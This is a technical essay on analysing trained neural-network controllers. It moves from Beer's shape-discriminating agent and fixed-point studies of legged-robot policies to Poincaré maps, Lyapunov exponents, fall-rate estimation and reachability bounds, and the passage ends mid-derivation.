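The agent first moves to centre any object, then scans back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the scans shrink until the agent stops. If it is a diamond, the agent pauses at the second reversal and then moves away.

Beer blended the two shapes to find where the agent's response changes. If R_C and R_D are the distances from the centre to the edge of the circle and the diamond in a given direction, the blend's edge is at distance (1 − α)R_C + αR_D, so α = 0 is a circle and α = 1 is a diamond. The agent had encountered only circles and diamonds during evolution. As α rises, its switch from catching to avoiding at about 0.3 is unsurprising, but it starts catching again at about 0.85, where the object is nearly a diamond.

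To find which feature mattered, Beer next added the diamond's corners to the circle one at a time. He found that a corner on either side triggers avoidance, while the corner facing the agent makes little difference. Ellipses, wedges and flat lines gave much the same results as the blends when he compared them by width. On average, the switch to avoidance came at a width of 33.1 and the odd catches at 40.3. So the agent catches objects 30 wide, avoids objects 42.4 wide, and catches some in between that it ought to avoid.

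His explanation starts with the closed loop as a whole. Its sixteen dimensions can't be drawn at once, so he tried combinations of three variables until he found a clear view, using x, y and the output of interneuron 9. In this view the 24 trajectories form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for those on the right, which wind around each other as the agent scans. For a circle they cross three times. At the fourth meeting they merge with the path of an object falling down the exact centre, and the agent stops beneath the object. For wider objects the same pattern happens earlier in the fall, and the bundles begin to unwind. By α = 0.5 they miss the final meeting and spread apart, so the agent avoids the object. By α = 0.8 the pattern happens so early that the bundles merge at what used to be the third crossing, which produces the unexpected catch.

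Two crossings remain, so there should be two more ranges of width, both beyond that of the normal diamond, in which the bundles merge and the agent catches the object. Beer tested this prediction with diamonds up to 100 units wide. The agent caught some of those between about 47.7 and 54.5 units wide, and its catches rose again, slowly, from about 59.

### From trajectory bundles down to single neurons

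Beer concedes that the bundles mostly describe the behaviour without explaining where it comes from. For the cause he separated the agent from its surroundings. Suppose the object hangs motionless at some point (x, y). The ray signals are then constant, and this network always settles to a steady state, which gives a steady horizontal velocity. Repeating the calculation for every point produces a map. In some regions the steady velocity brings the object towards the centre of view and in others it takes the object away. On the centreline there is a dead zone where the steady velocity is zero. (At some points the network has more than one steady state, and its history determines which it reaches.)

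A falling object keeps moving, so the neurons always lag behind the map. This lag, which Beer calls "neuronal inertia", produces the scanning. The agent overshoots the centre, enters the opposite centring region, turns round and overshoots again. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, discrimination dropped sharply. Under a circle, the agent eventually enters the dead zone with too little inertia to leave it. A diamond's avoidance regions are larger and reach higher, so they push the agent away before it reaches the dead zone.

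The map also shows why width matters. An object of width w just touches a ray of slope m along the lines y = m(x ± w/2). The top of the dead zone is where two such lines meet on the centreline, at y = m₆w/2, where m₆ is the slope of the sixth ray. Wider objects therefore have a higher dead zone, and the agent reaches it sooner. With an object 30 wide, the fourth crossing of the centreline comes 13.6 units below the top. If the same depth is enough to trap the agent at an earlier crossing, at height y, then catching should begin at a width of

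w = 2(y + 13.6)/m₆

Beer worked this out for the other three crossings, and the results agreed fairly well with the widths at which the extra catches began. Using one number from one case to predict the other three is a harder test than predicting only that more catches would exist. The map also suggested that the agent would avoid any object far enough to the side, even a circle, and it did.

Steady velocities don't explain why some trajectories enter the dead zone and come out again. Beer compared four runs: a circle caught, a circle missed, a diamond avoided and a diamond caught by mistake. In all four, the network was moving toward a state of zero velocity while the object was in the dead zone, but it reached that state before the object left in only two. The two circles followed similar paths but ended differently because the neurons were in different states when the circles entered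 the dead zone. The valleys of failure have the same cause. From those starting positions the scan runs late, and the agent passes through enough of an avoidance region to carry it out of the trap.

Finally, Beer traced the map to individual neurons. He left interneuron 10, which is almost always off, out of the analysis. Removing it lowers performance on diamonds only from 99.38% to 99.18%, but performance on circles falls from 95.08% to 88.77%. In the dead zone, where the object covers the central five rays or all seven, the other four interneurons fall silent because inhibition from the sensory neurons outweighs excitation. The sum of the velocities that these four would each produce alone closely matches the full map.

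The last scan under a circle also ends early, and the wiring suggests why. Interneuron 9 drives the scans from left to right. Signals from the right-hand rays usually switch it off, but on the final scan interneuron 12 becomes active and inhibits it sooner. If this inhibition is what ends the scan early, cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as the object enters the dead zone should make the agent overshoot and abandon the circle. The agent did so when Beer made the cut in simulation.

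All these tests ran in the simulator that supplied the equations, so they check Beer's reasoning but not his model. He also did not prove anything about all starting states. The bundles are drawings of 24 runs, and he writes that a complete picture of the sixteen-dimensional dynamics is impossible even for this agent.

### A second agent and a philosopher's objection

Beer had described the experiment in 1996 without analysing the result. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an undated MIT course paper, Fitzpatrick used that earlier description to evolve new agents to the same general design. His work therefore tests the method on an agent similar to Beer's, not on Beer's own. He considered a network of this kind with more than two neurons hard to analyse directly, so he first ran behavioural experiments and used them to narrow the search.

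In 1996, Beer speculated that the agent might be distinguishing smooth objects from pointed ones. Fitzpatrick found that every agent he evolved used width instead. Enlarging a circle to a diamond's width made the agent avoid it, and shrinking a diamond made the agent approach it. He guessed that Beer's original agent also used width, and the 2003 analysis supports his guess. When Fitzpatrick gave circles and diamonds equal widths, he managed to evolve only a fragile solution.

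He then gave one ray at a time input from the opposite shape to the one the other rays were sensing. Only two of the seven rays mattered, and the agent's response depended on the gap between their active periods. He also slightly perturbed the interneurons at different moments. Perturbing two of the five could reverse the outcome, but only within a limited period.

Both agents respond to width, but they differ in the details. Fitzpatrick's agent commits itself during that period and then ignores changes of shape, whereas Beer's can still respond to such changes until very late in the fall. Fitzpatrick's agent moved toward objects about 20 to 30 units wide and away from all the other widths he tried, up to 60. Beer's catches some objects around 40 and 50 units wide. The comparison is imperfect because Fitzpatrick's rays covered twice the angle, and his coarse set of widths could have missed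 a narrow range that his agent would catch. Still, anyone who used Beer's agent to predict the behavior of Fitzpatrick's would have expected catches that Fitzpatrick did not see.

The philosopher Andy Clark raised a different objection in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary published with Beer's analysis. He admires the modelling but doubts that it will extend to more complex agents. Beer treats neurons, body and surroundings alike, as variables in one set of equations. Clark imagines a child playing the same game who makes a wrong move and immediately knows it is wrong, but can't stop. He thinks a description of her must separate what she judges from what she does, which probably means treating some inner state as representing the object's shape. This gap between judging and acting can't arise in Beer's agent because it uses one small network for everything.

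Clark also questions Beer's account of when the agent decides. Beer swapped circles for diamonds while they were falling, found that a late swap could still change the outcome, and concluded that there was no decision separate from the movement. Clark replies that Beer is treating a decision as an irreversible commitment, when people often decide firmly and later change their minds.

Beer partly answers Clark's point in his analysis. He looked for neurons that stood for circles, corners or width and found none, and he writes that he would accept the term "representation" wherever someone could reliably identify such states. Describing what this agent judges would therefore add nothing to predictions of its behavior, and Clark disputes none of those predictions. Clark's point is stronger for a controller with separate parts for estimating its position and choosing an action. After a crash,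 an engineer would want to know whether the estimate or the action was wrong, and equations that treat all variables alike don't distinguish the two. In control, it is more useful to time a decision by when the agent irreversibly commits, because that is the last moment at which a correction can help.

### Fixed points in the memory of a walking robot

Beer's map rests on finding the states in which a network would stay if its input stopped changing. These are its *fixed points*, and researchers now search for them in much larger recurrent networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the standard recipe. If F(h, x) is the network's next memory state, given its present state h and an input x, the analyst looks for values of h that minimise

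q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

q is zero at a fixed point. The analyst linearises F there to see which small deviations grow. If all deviations shrink, the fixed point is an attractor. If some shrink and others grow, it is a *saddle*.

For the one-variable controller, a search of the closed-loop equations finds the stable state at 0 and the two unstable balance points, at 5 and −5, that bound the region of attraction. The search needs the plant's equations to find these points. Applied to the policy alone, it finds nothing, because this policy has no memory and so no state that could stay fixed.

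Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, carried out such a search on policies trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot with twelve motors. Each policy contained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, with 128 units that hold two numbers each. The researchers trained one policy with error signals passed back through 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) and another with only 4, and they pushed the robot at random while training both. In tests with sideways shoves, the 16-step policy reliably withstood forces of about three times the robot's weight from either side. The 4-step policy withstood 2.5 times the robot's weight from one side and 1.5 times from the other.

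The sturdier network had three fixed points: two attractors with a saddle between them. The more fragile one had seven, four of them saddles. When Rush and colleagues set the sensory input to zero and commanded the robots to stand, the robot with the sturdier network stood almost still, while the other stepped on the spot. They link the stepping to the more complicated arrangement of fixed points.

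The count is limited evidence, partly because it compares only one network of each kind. The fixed points were also found with the sensors silenced, so they describe the memory on its own, as if Beer had drawn his map for a single position of the object. They don't locate the states from which the robot would recover. Rush and colleagues also trained a policy with no memory as a benchmark. It had no such fixed points, and it withstood shoves better than the 4-step policy.

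*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task tend to share an arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely. Its examples are tasks such as storing bits and generating sine waves, with no plant in the loop. If the finding also held for controllers, an analyst could study one network and apply the result to others trained on the same task. However, Rush's two walking policies had three and seven fixed points after training on the same task, though with different training settings.

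Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most, showed that during walking the memory's 256 numbers mostly trace a loop in a few dimensions, once per gait cycle. Rush and colleagues nudged the sturdy network's memory at different moments. A nudge along the loop shifted the timing of the gait, while an equal nudge at right angles to it had almost no lasting effect.

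### Memory cells, reflexes and repeating loops

In a follow-up, *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024), the same group moved from studying fixed points to studying how a robot recovers from a shove. They pushed a simulated ANYmal sideways for 80 milliseconds with a force of 3.5 times its weight. Their best policy, trained on rough ground with random pushes, almost always recovered if the shove came at one particular moment in the gait, but it recovered only 54.1% of the time when averaged over the whole cycle. In successful recoveries, the right hind leg swung out quickly and widened the robot's stance.

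To find what drove this reflex, the researchers held selected signals constant and repeated the shove at the favourable moment. Without its reading of sideways velocity, the robot never recovered, and without its roll rate, the recovery rate fell from 100% to 12%. Removing the roll rate had made no visible difference to ordinary walking, so someone who watched only undisturbed runs would have had no reason to think it important. The memory also mattered more for recovery than for ordinary walking. With all of it held constant, the robot still walked at 1.6 metres per second instead of 2, but holding seven of the 128 memory cells constant during a shove cut recovery from 100% to 3%.

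These experiments identify parts that the reflex needs. Beer went further by deriving from the equations when the behaviour would fail and at what value of a physical quantity.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, analyze the policy's memory and the state of its environment together, as one hybrid system. The system jumps at the end of each episode, when the agent returns to its start but keeps its memory. They used reinforcement learning or an evolutionary method to train several kinds of recurrent network to navigate small mazes or play simple video games. After a few episodes on a new task, the network's memory settled into a closed loop.

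To check that the loops were stable, they ran each system twice from almost the same state and recorded the separation δ between the runs. The average of log(δₜ₊₁/δₜ) is negative if the runs converge. Over 1,000 steps, it was consistently negative for trained networks and positive for random ones.

The value of such an indicator depends on the number of steps it covers, as the one-variable controller shows. Two runs that start close together near 4.9 move apart by a factor of 1.2 per step for twenty steps, until they are 38 times as far apart as at the start, and then converge on zero. The indicator is +0.18 over twenty steps and about −0.68 over a thousand. The negative value correctly indicates that neighbouring runs end up together, but it doesn't show that the boundary of the region of attraction is only 0.1 away.

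The resets also help create the loops by putting the agent through the same situation repeatedly. Li and colleagues argue that resets alone are not enough, because the memory must also produce the actions that recreate its own inputs. They found such self-sustaining loops only in trained networks, and they accept that tasks without episodes may lead to something else. Their mazes and games have none of the mechanics of a legged robot, so the result offers a promising way to set up the problem for such a robot, but no evidence yet of how it would turn out.

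### Does prediction need understanding?

Predicting a single run requires no understanding of the system. Anyone can get from x = 4.9 to x = 1.166 by multiplying through twenty steps, and a computer can advance Beer's sixteen equations without using the concepts of bundles or dead zones. Beer found the odd catches near α = 0.85 this way, by running the simulator over a range of shapes. A similar sweep over wider diamonds would have found the other two ranges.

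Choosing which sweep to run is difficult. Size, speed, shape, sensor faults and delays can all vary, alone or together, and simulation covers only the cases that someone thinks to test. The 10,000 random falls included only circles and normal diamonds, so ten million more of them would not have revealed that the agent catches objects 50 units wide. Beer's explanation identified width as the variable to test and gave approximate values to try.

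A partial explanation can be enough for prediction. Beer predicted the extra catches from how the bundles unwind, before he had explained why they wind. Candadai's *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021) lists other uses of a model, including guiding experiments and showing that a mechanism is possible. Guiding experiments is probably the most valuable of these for an engineer, who can use the model to choose the next test. However, understanding a controller doesn't guarantee that it will work. Beer could explain the valleys of failure once he had seen them, but he didn't show that there were no others.

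Explaining a controller takes far more work as its network grows. Beer's network has 70 connections, half of them mirror images of the rest, and he could ignore one interneuron in five. Rush and colleagues' 2024 policy has roughly 420,000 weights, judging by the layer sizes they report. Testing every set of seven cells among its 128 would take about 95 billion experiments, so they silenced random sets and looked for cells that were silenced unusually often when the policy failed.

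Fixed points are easier to find when the model is piecewise linear. *Learning Transferable Policies from Action-free Time Series Through Dynamical Embeddings* (2026) trains a recurrent model of the plant in which only P of the units are ReLUs and the rest are linear. Each combination of active and inactive ReLUs defines a region where, under a constant action, the model has the form z' = Mz + c. A fixed point can therefore be computed without a search as z = (I − M)⁻¹c, provided that the result lies inside the region. P ReLUs can give 2^P regions, so it is more practical to examine only those the controller visits.

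Candadai recommends information theory, which measures how much knowing one part of a system reduces uncertainty about another and applies to networks of any size. Researchers would still need experiments to find causes, though. In Fitzpatrick's agent, the activity of every interneuron was correlated with the object's width, but only two interneurons could change the outcome when perturbed.

The most hopeful sign for large networks is that their activity often stays close to a few dimensions, as it did in the walking robots. An analyst might then be able to work with only a few variables, as Beer did when he chose three out of sixteen. Choosing them from normal operation is risky, because principal components summarise only what varies in the recorded runs and may miss cells that matter when the robot is disturbed. Rush and colleagues found the seven critical memory cells only by shoving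 the robot while they silenced parts of its network.

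## Predicting where a trained policy ends up from where it starts

An engineer may be able to predict whether a robot will recover from a stumble without explaining its network, using only how the state at each footfall depends on the state at the one before. The rule that connects the two states is called the *Poincaré map*. Engineers can compute it for any controller they can simulate, because the policy is just one part of the program that simulates the robot's motion between footfalls. Akbari Hamed and colleagues tested their hand-designed quadruped gait with this map, and the calculation is the same for a trained network.

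### From one footfall to the next

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, describe the procedure for four-legged robots with neural network policies:

1. Choose an event that happens once in every cycle, such as the left front foot reaching the ground while moving downward.
2. Record the state x at each such event. The Poincaré map P takes each recorded state to the next, so xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ).
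3. Find the state x* that the map leaves unchanged, P(x*) = x*. The regular gait passes through this fixed point once per cycle.
4. Linearise the map there. A small deviation ξ from x* then changes from one cycle to the next as ξₖ₊₁ = Aξₖ, where the matrix A holds the slopes of P.
5. Calculate the eigenvalues of A. The gait is stable if they all have magnitudes below 1.

An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves the corresponding error in every cycle, so only 1/32 of it remains after five cycles.

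Nobody can write P as a usable formula for a walking robot with a trained network, but engineers can estimate the slopes of P in simulation. *ULT-model* (2024), a paper on one-legged hopping, does this with central differences. The engineer simulates one cycle with one state variable slightly above its value at the fixed point, and another with it the same amount below. Dividing the difference between the two results by twice the change gives one column of A. A quadruped with 36 state variables needs about 70 runs, two for each of the 35 variables that the event doesn't fix.

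The changes have to be small. In the one-variable controller, where every time step can serve as the event, changes of 0.1 give the correct slope of 0.5, but changes of 2 give 0.7 because they reach past the motor limit at 10/7. A trained network with many narrow regions needs correspondingly small changes.

Zhang and colleagues use the map to explain why a network can learn to walk from very little data. Near a stable gait, the correction the controller must make is roughly proportional to the deviation, and a ReLU network is affine within each of its regions. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the number of coefficients in that correction, not on the number of weights. After training on a few seconds of demonstration, their policies made real quadruped robots walk forward, backward and sideways.

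Some learned controllers settle into a repeating cycle. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2018), a trained policy sets the parameters of a controller for the two-legged robot RABBIT, and the walking motion converges to a steady cycle. But engineers had designed the underlying controller to produce one, and a policy that commands the joints directly has no such built-in structure.

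### A humanoid's gait in twelve numbers

The eigenvalue test covers only small deviations, and the polynomial method that Chakraborty and colleagues used on the F/A-18 handles at most about ten states. Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, try to estimate regions of attraction for much larger systems. They trained three controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation. One bounces a ball on a paddle to a set height, and the other two keep a one-legged hopper and a Unitree G1 humanoid moving forward at constant speed.

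They recorded the state just before each impact, measuring the legged robots' positions relative to the foot, and discarded impacts in which the foot slid or chattered. They trained three networks together. An *encoder* compresses the state x into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent* state z, and a *decoder* D turns z back into a full state. A third network, g, predicts the next latent state from the current one, so it is a Poincaré map in the compressed space. Training penalised errors in reconstructing the state, in predicting the next impact and in predicting a run of six or eight impacts.

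| System | State variables | Latent variables | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle-ball | 4 | 2 | 40,960 |
| Hopper | 8 | 4 | 81,920 |
| Humanoid | 59 | 12 | 108,403 |

Compression can work because some errors shrink much faster than others. If a map has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, after five cycles 59% of the error along the first eigenvector remains, but only 0.001% of the error along the second. The states soon lie close to a line, and one number describes them well. In a nonlinear system, the line becomes a curved surface. Werner and colleagues prove that a smooth surface of dimension k needs at most 2k latent variables if the map keeps states on the surface.

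Werner and colleagues tested the predictions on 3,000 unseen runs per system. They encoded the first state of each run, applied g repeatedly, and decoded the results. They plot the errors without giving summary figures. The errors generally shrink over a run instead of accumulating, which they attribute to training on whole runs and to the stability of the controllers. That stability makes the result less impressive, because when every run converges to the same gait, even a crude model that always predicts that gait becomes accurate in the end. In the one-variable example, a guess of x = 0 after ten steps is within 0.001 of the true value for every start between −1 and 1.

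Predicting the region of attraction is a harder test. Werner and colleagues linearise g at its fixed point to get a matrix Q, then solve QᵀPQ − P + I = 0 for P. With the fixed point at zero, V(z) = zᵀPz is a Lyapunov function for the linearised map. They look for the largest ellipsoid V ≤ c in which V doesn't increase under the full latent map g.

For the one-variable controller, this procedure finds the region of attraction, which the eigenvalue alone does not give. Q is 0.5, so P is 4/3 and V is 4x²/3. V decreases for every nonzero x between −5 and 5 and increases outside that range, so the region found is exact. For the network that uses only half the motor's strength, the procedure finds the boundary at 2.5, although the eigenvalue is the same. An ellipsoid in twelve dimensions will rarely fit the region of attraction so well. Werner and colleagues also find c by sampling, so their region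 is estimated, not proven.

They drew 2,000 points from each predicted region, decoded them and started the full simulation from the resulting states. Of these runs, 99.9 ± 0.1% were stable, meaning the height stayed above a set threshold for the whole run. For comparison, they sampled a box as wide as the ellipsoid's longest axis, and on the humanoid 75.6 ± 10.1% of those runs were stable.

Almost no runs that started inside the predicted region failed, which is a strong result for a humanoid but weaker evidence of where the real boundary lies. Many of the safe states in the box are probably outside the ellipsoid, and Werner and colleagues call their estimate conservative. To show that the predicted boundary was accurate, they would also need to find that runs starting just outside it usually fail.

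A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which stability in the latent space implies stability of the robot. Suppose the robot's Poincaré map keeps states on a smooth surface M, and encoding and then decoding a state on M returns it exactly. If the latent map has a stable fixed point z*, then the decoded state D(z*) is a stable fixed point of the robot's map on M. Every latent state on the encoded surface that converges to z* decodes to a state from which the robot converges to D(z*).

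The theorem covers only deviations along M. In the two-variable system x' = 0.5x, y' = 1.1y, the line y = 0 is a surface of the required kind, and x halves at every step on it. But any deviation in y, however small, grows by 10% per step, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. To conclude that the whole robot is stable, we also need to know that it returns to M quickly enough, which Werner and colleagues write "remains an assumption".

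There is some reason to accept this assumption, because if runs from widely spread starting states all end up near one surface, something in the closed loop is drawing them there. However, the 99.9% figure doesn't test the assumption, because the decoder generated every starting state. These states lie on a surface of at most twelve dimensions, while the humanoid's state has 58 independent dimensions, so a shove could put the robot in a state that no decoded point resembles.

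### Maps of attraction and repulsion

HALO's ellipsoid must be centred on a stable fixed point. *Morse Graphs* (2022) doesn't require a stable fixed point or a formula for the controller. It divides the state space into cells, works out which cells lead to which, and summarises the result as a graph that shows where runs end up and from which cells. The number of cells limits this approach. With ten divisions per variable, two variables need 100 cells and eight need 100 million. The follow-up, *MORALS* (2023), therefore compresses the state with an autoencoder first. It gave promising predictions for a humanoid with 67 dimensions and a three-fingered manipulator with 96, though it distinguishes only desired from undesired outcomes.

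Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, draw two maps of a trained policy. The first shows repulsion. For each starting state they calculate the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*

σ = (1/T) ln s

where s is the largest factor by which T steps stretch a small deviation from that state. They interpret ridges of high σ as barriers that steer runs away from danger. The second map shows attraction. They start many runs at random and count where they are after T steps, so that a trap appears as a peak away from the goal.

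The one-variable controller shows why an analyst needs both maps. With T = 20, σ is 0.18 for every start above about 4.89, including starts above 5 that never return. The repulsion map gives a warning near the boundary but has no distinct feature at 5 itself. The attraction map separates the two sides because runs that start below 5 end near zero.

Nasir and Zenati also compute a score from the attraction map by comparing the peaks away from the goal with the peak at the goal. A second version of the score gives less weight to peaks from which new runs still reach the goal. In a small grid world with a U-shaped obstacle, a trained policy scored 1.23 on the first version and 0.07 on the second, because most of the apparent traps were places that runs passed through on their way to the goal.

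Nasir and Zenati then examined ready-made policies for three standard control tasks. Both scores were zero for a car that has to build up speed to leave a valley and for a pendulum that has to swing upright and balance. Both were 3.9 for a lunar lander, whose policy they call "demonstrably unsafe". The evidence for the lander is weaker than that phrase suggests, because they varied only its position, out of eight state variables, and started the speeds and angle at zero. Counting successful landings from varied starting speeds and angles would test the claim more directly.

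Under the local guarantee, if σ is at most σ_max throughout a convex region, two runs that start there a distance d apart are at most d·exp(σ_max T) apart after T steps. For the pendulum, σ_max was 0.7158 within 1.6 of the goal, and T was 20. To guarantee a final separation below 0.05, the initial difference must be below 3 × 10⁻⁸.

No sensor is that accurate, yet every run in the same policy's attraction map ended at the goal. The bound is pessimistic because it applies the worst stretching anywhere in the region to every pair of runs. It works much better where deviations shrink everywhere. For the one-variable controller with |x| up to 10/7, σ is −0.69, and the bound correctly shows that differences shrink by a factor of about a million in twenty steps. The pendulum's guarantee also depends on finding the true maximum of σ, and a grid calculation can miss a higher value between grid points.

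### How far ahead anyone can predict

Over a very long run, the stretching rate of a small error settles to the largest *Lyapunov exponent*,

λ = lim (1/t) ln(|δₜ| / |δ₀|)

where δ₀ is the initial error, taken to be vanishingly small, and δₜ is the error t steps later, with t going to infinity. A small error thus grows roughly as exp(λt). If λ is 0.1 per step, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 after ln(1000)/0.1, or about 69 steps. A sensor ten times as accurate extends this by only 23 steps.

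*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. This rule of thumb is too strict when the initial measurement is accurate, because an error grows only by a factor of 2.7 over one Lyapunov time, which is ten steps in the example.

A system with n state variables has n Lyapunov exponents, one for each direction in which errors can grow or shrink. If the largest is positive but their sum is negative, neighbouring runs separate quickly but stay within a bounded region, and the system is called *chaotic*. A chaotic system can be deterministic, but predicting its exact state far ahead would require knowing its starting state exactly.

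Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for policies trained on seven simulated tasks with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, which also learns a model of the plant. For each policy, they introduced deviations of 0.0001 and followed them for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps to keep them small. They repeated this from twenty starting states and averaged the results.

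On the three simplest tasks (moving a point mass, and balancing or swinging up a pole on a cart), policies trained with SAC and TD3 had negative Lyapunov exponents, so neighbouring runs converged. Dreamer V3 policies had small positive exponents. On the other four tasks, which involve a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah", policies from all three methods were chaotic. With no control, the largest exponent was zero on every task, so the sensitivity to the starting state came from the policies.

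With an SAC policy, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps. The total reward also varied considerably from run to run.

Young and Pugeault think that the reward function is partly responsible. The humanoid's walking reward, for example, depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. It doesn't directly reward control of the arms or the exact position of each leg, and small errors there can grow until they affect the rest of the body.

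The first remedy was to make Dreamer V3 predict three possible futures and to penalise policies for which the predictions spread apart. The exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065 for keeping the walker upright, but only from 0.161 to 0.141 for walking, and it rose for swinging up the pole.

Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, take a more direct approach. They train a policy as usual, run it from 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest reward as a reference. They then replace the reward with one based on how closely the robot follows this run in every variable it observes, and continue training. The table shows some of the results for SAC and for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common training method. The highest possible reward is about 1,000.

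| Method and task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, walker walking | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 976 | 974 |
| SAC, humanoid walking | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 920 | 940 |
| SAC, humanoid running | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 282 | 346 |
| PPO, walker walking | 0.0455 | 0.0526 | 961 | 904 |
| PPO, walker running | 0.1068 | 0.0635 | 656 | 635 |
| PPO, humanoid walking | 0.0117 | 0.0048 | 28 | 4 |

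At the SAC humanoid's original walking exponent, an error of 0.001 would grow to 1 in about 36 steps. After the extra training, this would take about 2,000 steps, twice the length of a test run. The remaining exponent is close to zero, the lowest value a walker can achieve, because a robot slightly ahead in its cycle stays slightly ahead, and that error neither grows nor shrinks. The Poincaré map avoids this complication by comparing states at the same event in each cycle.

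Young and Pugeault report a roughly tenfold reduction in the exponent for both training methods, but the PPO exponents fell by a factor of about three at most, and one rose. A low exponent also isn't a sign of good control. The PPO humanoid had a low exponent from the beginning, but its reward was low too, and a robot lying still on the floor would be very easy to predict. Young and Pugeault add that the method may fail when the robot starts far from the states that produced the reference run.

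### Chaotic walking without falling

A chaotic gait can still keep a robot upright. In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, Talele and Byl (2019) trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk on flat ground and recorded its state each time the left foot landed. Over 250 gait cycles without any pushes, the states never settled into a repeating pattern, but they stayed in a bounded region near a curved surface and the robot didn't fall.

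This gait never approaches a fixed point, so eigenvalues calculated at one wouldn't describe it, and HALO's ellipsoid would have no suitable centre. Predictions of exact footfalls also soon become inaccurate. But Talele and Byl developed a method for predicting how often the robot will fall. Their program starts a list with one recorded state and simulates a full gait cycle from it with each of several possible pushes. It adds every resulting state that isn't close to one already on the list, then repeats the process from the new states until it finds no more. All falls count as a single state that the robot can't leave.

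Once the engineer assigns a probability to each push, the list becomes a table of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. The table's second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the probability that the robot completes another cycle without falling, once it has walked long enough for its starting state not to matter. The expected number of cycles before a fall is then 1/(1 − λ₂). If λ₂ is 0.99, the robot falls after 100 cycles on average.

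Talele and Byl applied this to two policies. In each cycle, the robot had a 60% chance of receiving a 1,000-newton push lasting 0.008 seconds. The policy trained without pushes lasted about 32 cycles on average, and the one trained with pushes lasted about 10,467. The second policy also visited a much smaller range of states, which the program covered with 857 points, compared with 28,757 for the first. Both policies were chaotic when the robot wasn't pushed, so chaos alone gives little indication of how easily a robot falls.

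They also found that combinations of pushes matter. According to the table, the second policy never fell with only forward pushes of 600 newtons or with only backward pushes, but it fell about once in 32,000 cycles when both kinds occurred. "Never" is approximate, because the program treats nearby states as identical, and in a chaotic system nearby states can lead to different outcomes. Even so, an engineer who tested each direction separately would have had no warning of these falls.

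## Bounding every run from a set of starting states

Talele and Byl's method treats nearby states as identical, and a simulation follows only one starting state at a time, so both leave gaps between the states they test. *Reachability analysis* closes these gaps by following a whole set of starting states at once. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time after starting from any state in the set. Its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, so programs compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set guaranteed to contain it.

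For a network controller, the program repeats four operations:

1. Enclose the current set of states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over every state in that shape.
3. Use the plant's equations to enclose every state that can follow, including those between one action and the next.
4. Check whether this enclosure overlaps the unsafe set. If it doesn't, continue from it.

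If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe set before the time limit, no run of the model from the starting set enters the unsafe set within that time.

### Two steps from [1, 2]

Suppose the one-variable closed loop, x' = 1.2x − clip(0.7x, −1, 1), starts anywhere in [1, 2]. States up to 10/7 halve, giving values from 0.5 to about 0.71. States above 10/7 follow x' = 1.2x − 1, giving values from about 0.71 to 1.4. The true set after one step is therefore [0.5, 1.4]. All of it lies below 10/7, so every state halves in the next step and the set becomes [0.25, 0.7].

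The simplest way to compute an over-approximation is *interval arithmetic*, which bounds each part of a formula separately and adds the bounds. For x in [1, 2], 1.2x lies in [1.2, 2.4] and the action lies in [−1, −0.7], so the sum lies in [0.2, 1.7]. Repeating the calculation gives the following enclosures:

| Step | True set | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1.4] | [0.2, 1.7] |
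| 2 | [0.25, 0.7] | [−0.76, 1.9] |
| 3 | [0.13, 0.35] | [−1.91, 2.81] |
| 4 | [0.06, 0.18] | [−3.29, 4.37] |
| 5 | [0.03, 0.09] | [−4.95, 6.25] |

By step 5, the enclosure extends past the balance point at 5, beyond which no run recovers, although every actual run is within 0.09 of zero. The enclosure is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the action and the state as independent, when feedback works by making the action oppose the state. The lower bound of 0.2 combines x = 1 with an action of −1, but the controller uses that action only when x is at least 10/7. In the middle mode, the controller subtracts 0.7x from 1.2x, so the width of the set halves at each step. Interval arithmetic adds the two widths instead, so the enclosure becomes 1.9 times as wide.

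### Keeping the action tied to the state

*Linear bound propagation* bounds the action with straight-line functions of the state instead of fixed numbers. In its network form, the controller is u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1). The first neuron is on throughout [1, 2], so its output is exactly 0.7x + 1. The second neuron switches on at 10/7. Its output is never below 0 and, within [1, 2], never above 0.4x − 0.4, the line that joins its values at the two ends. The action therefore lies between −0.7x and −0.3x − 0.4, and adding the plant's 1.2x gives

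0.5x ≤ x' ≤ 0.9x − 0.4

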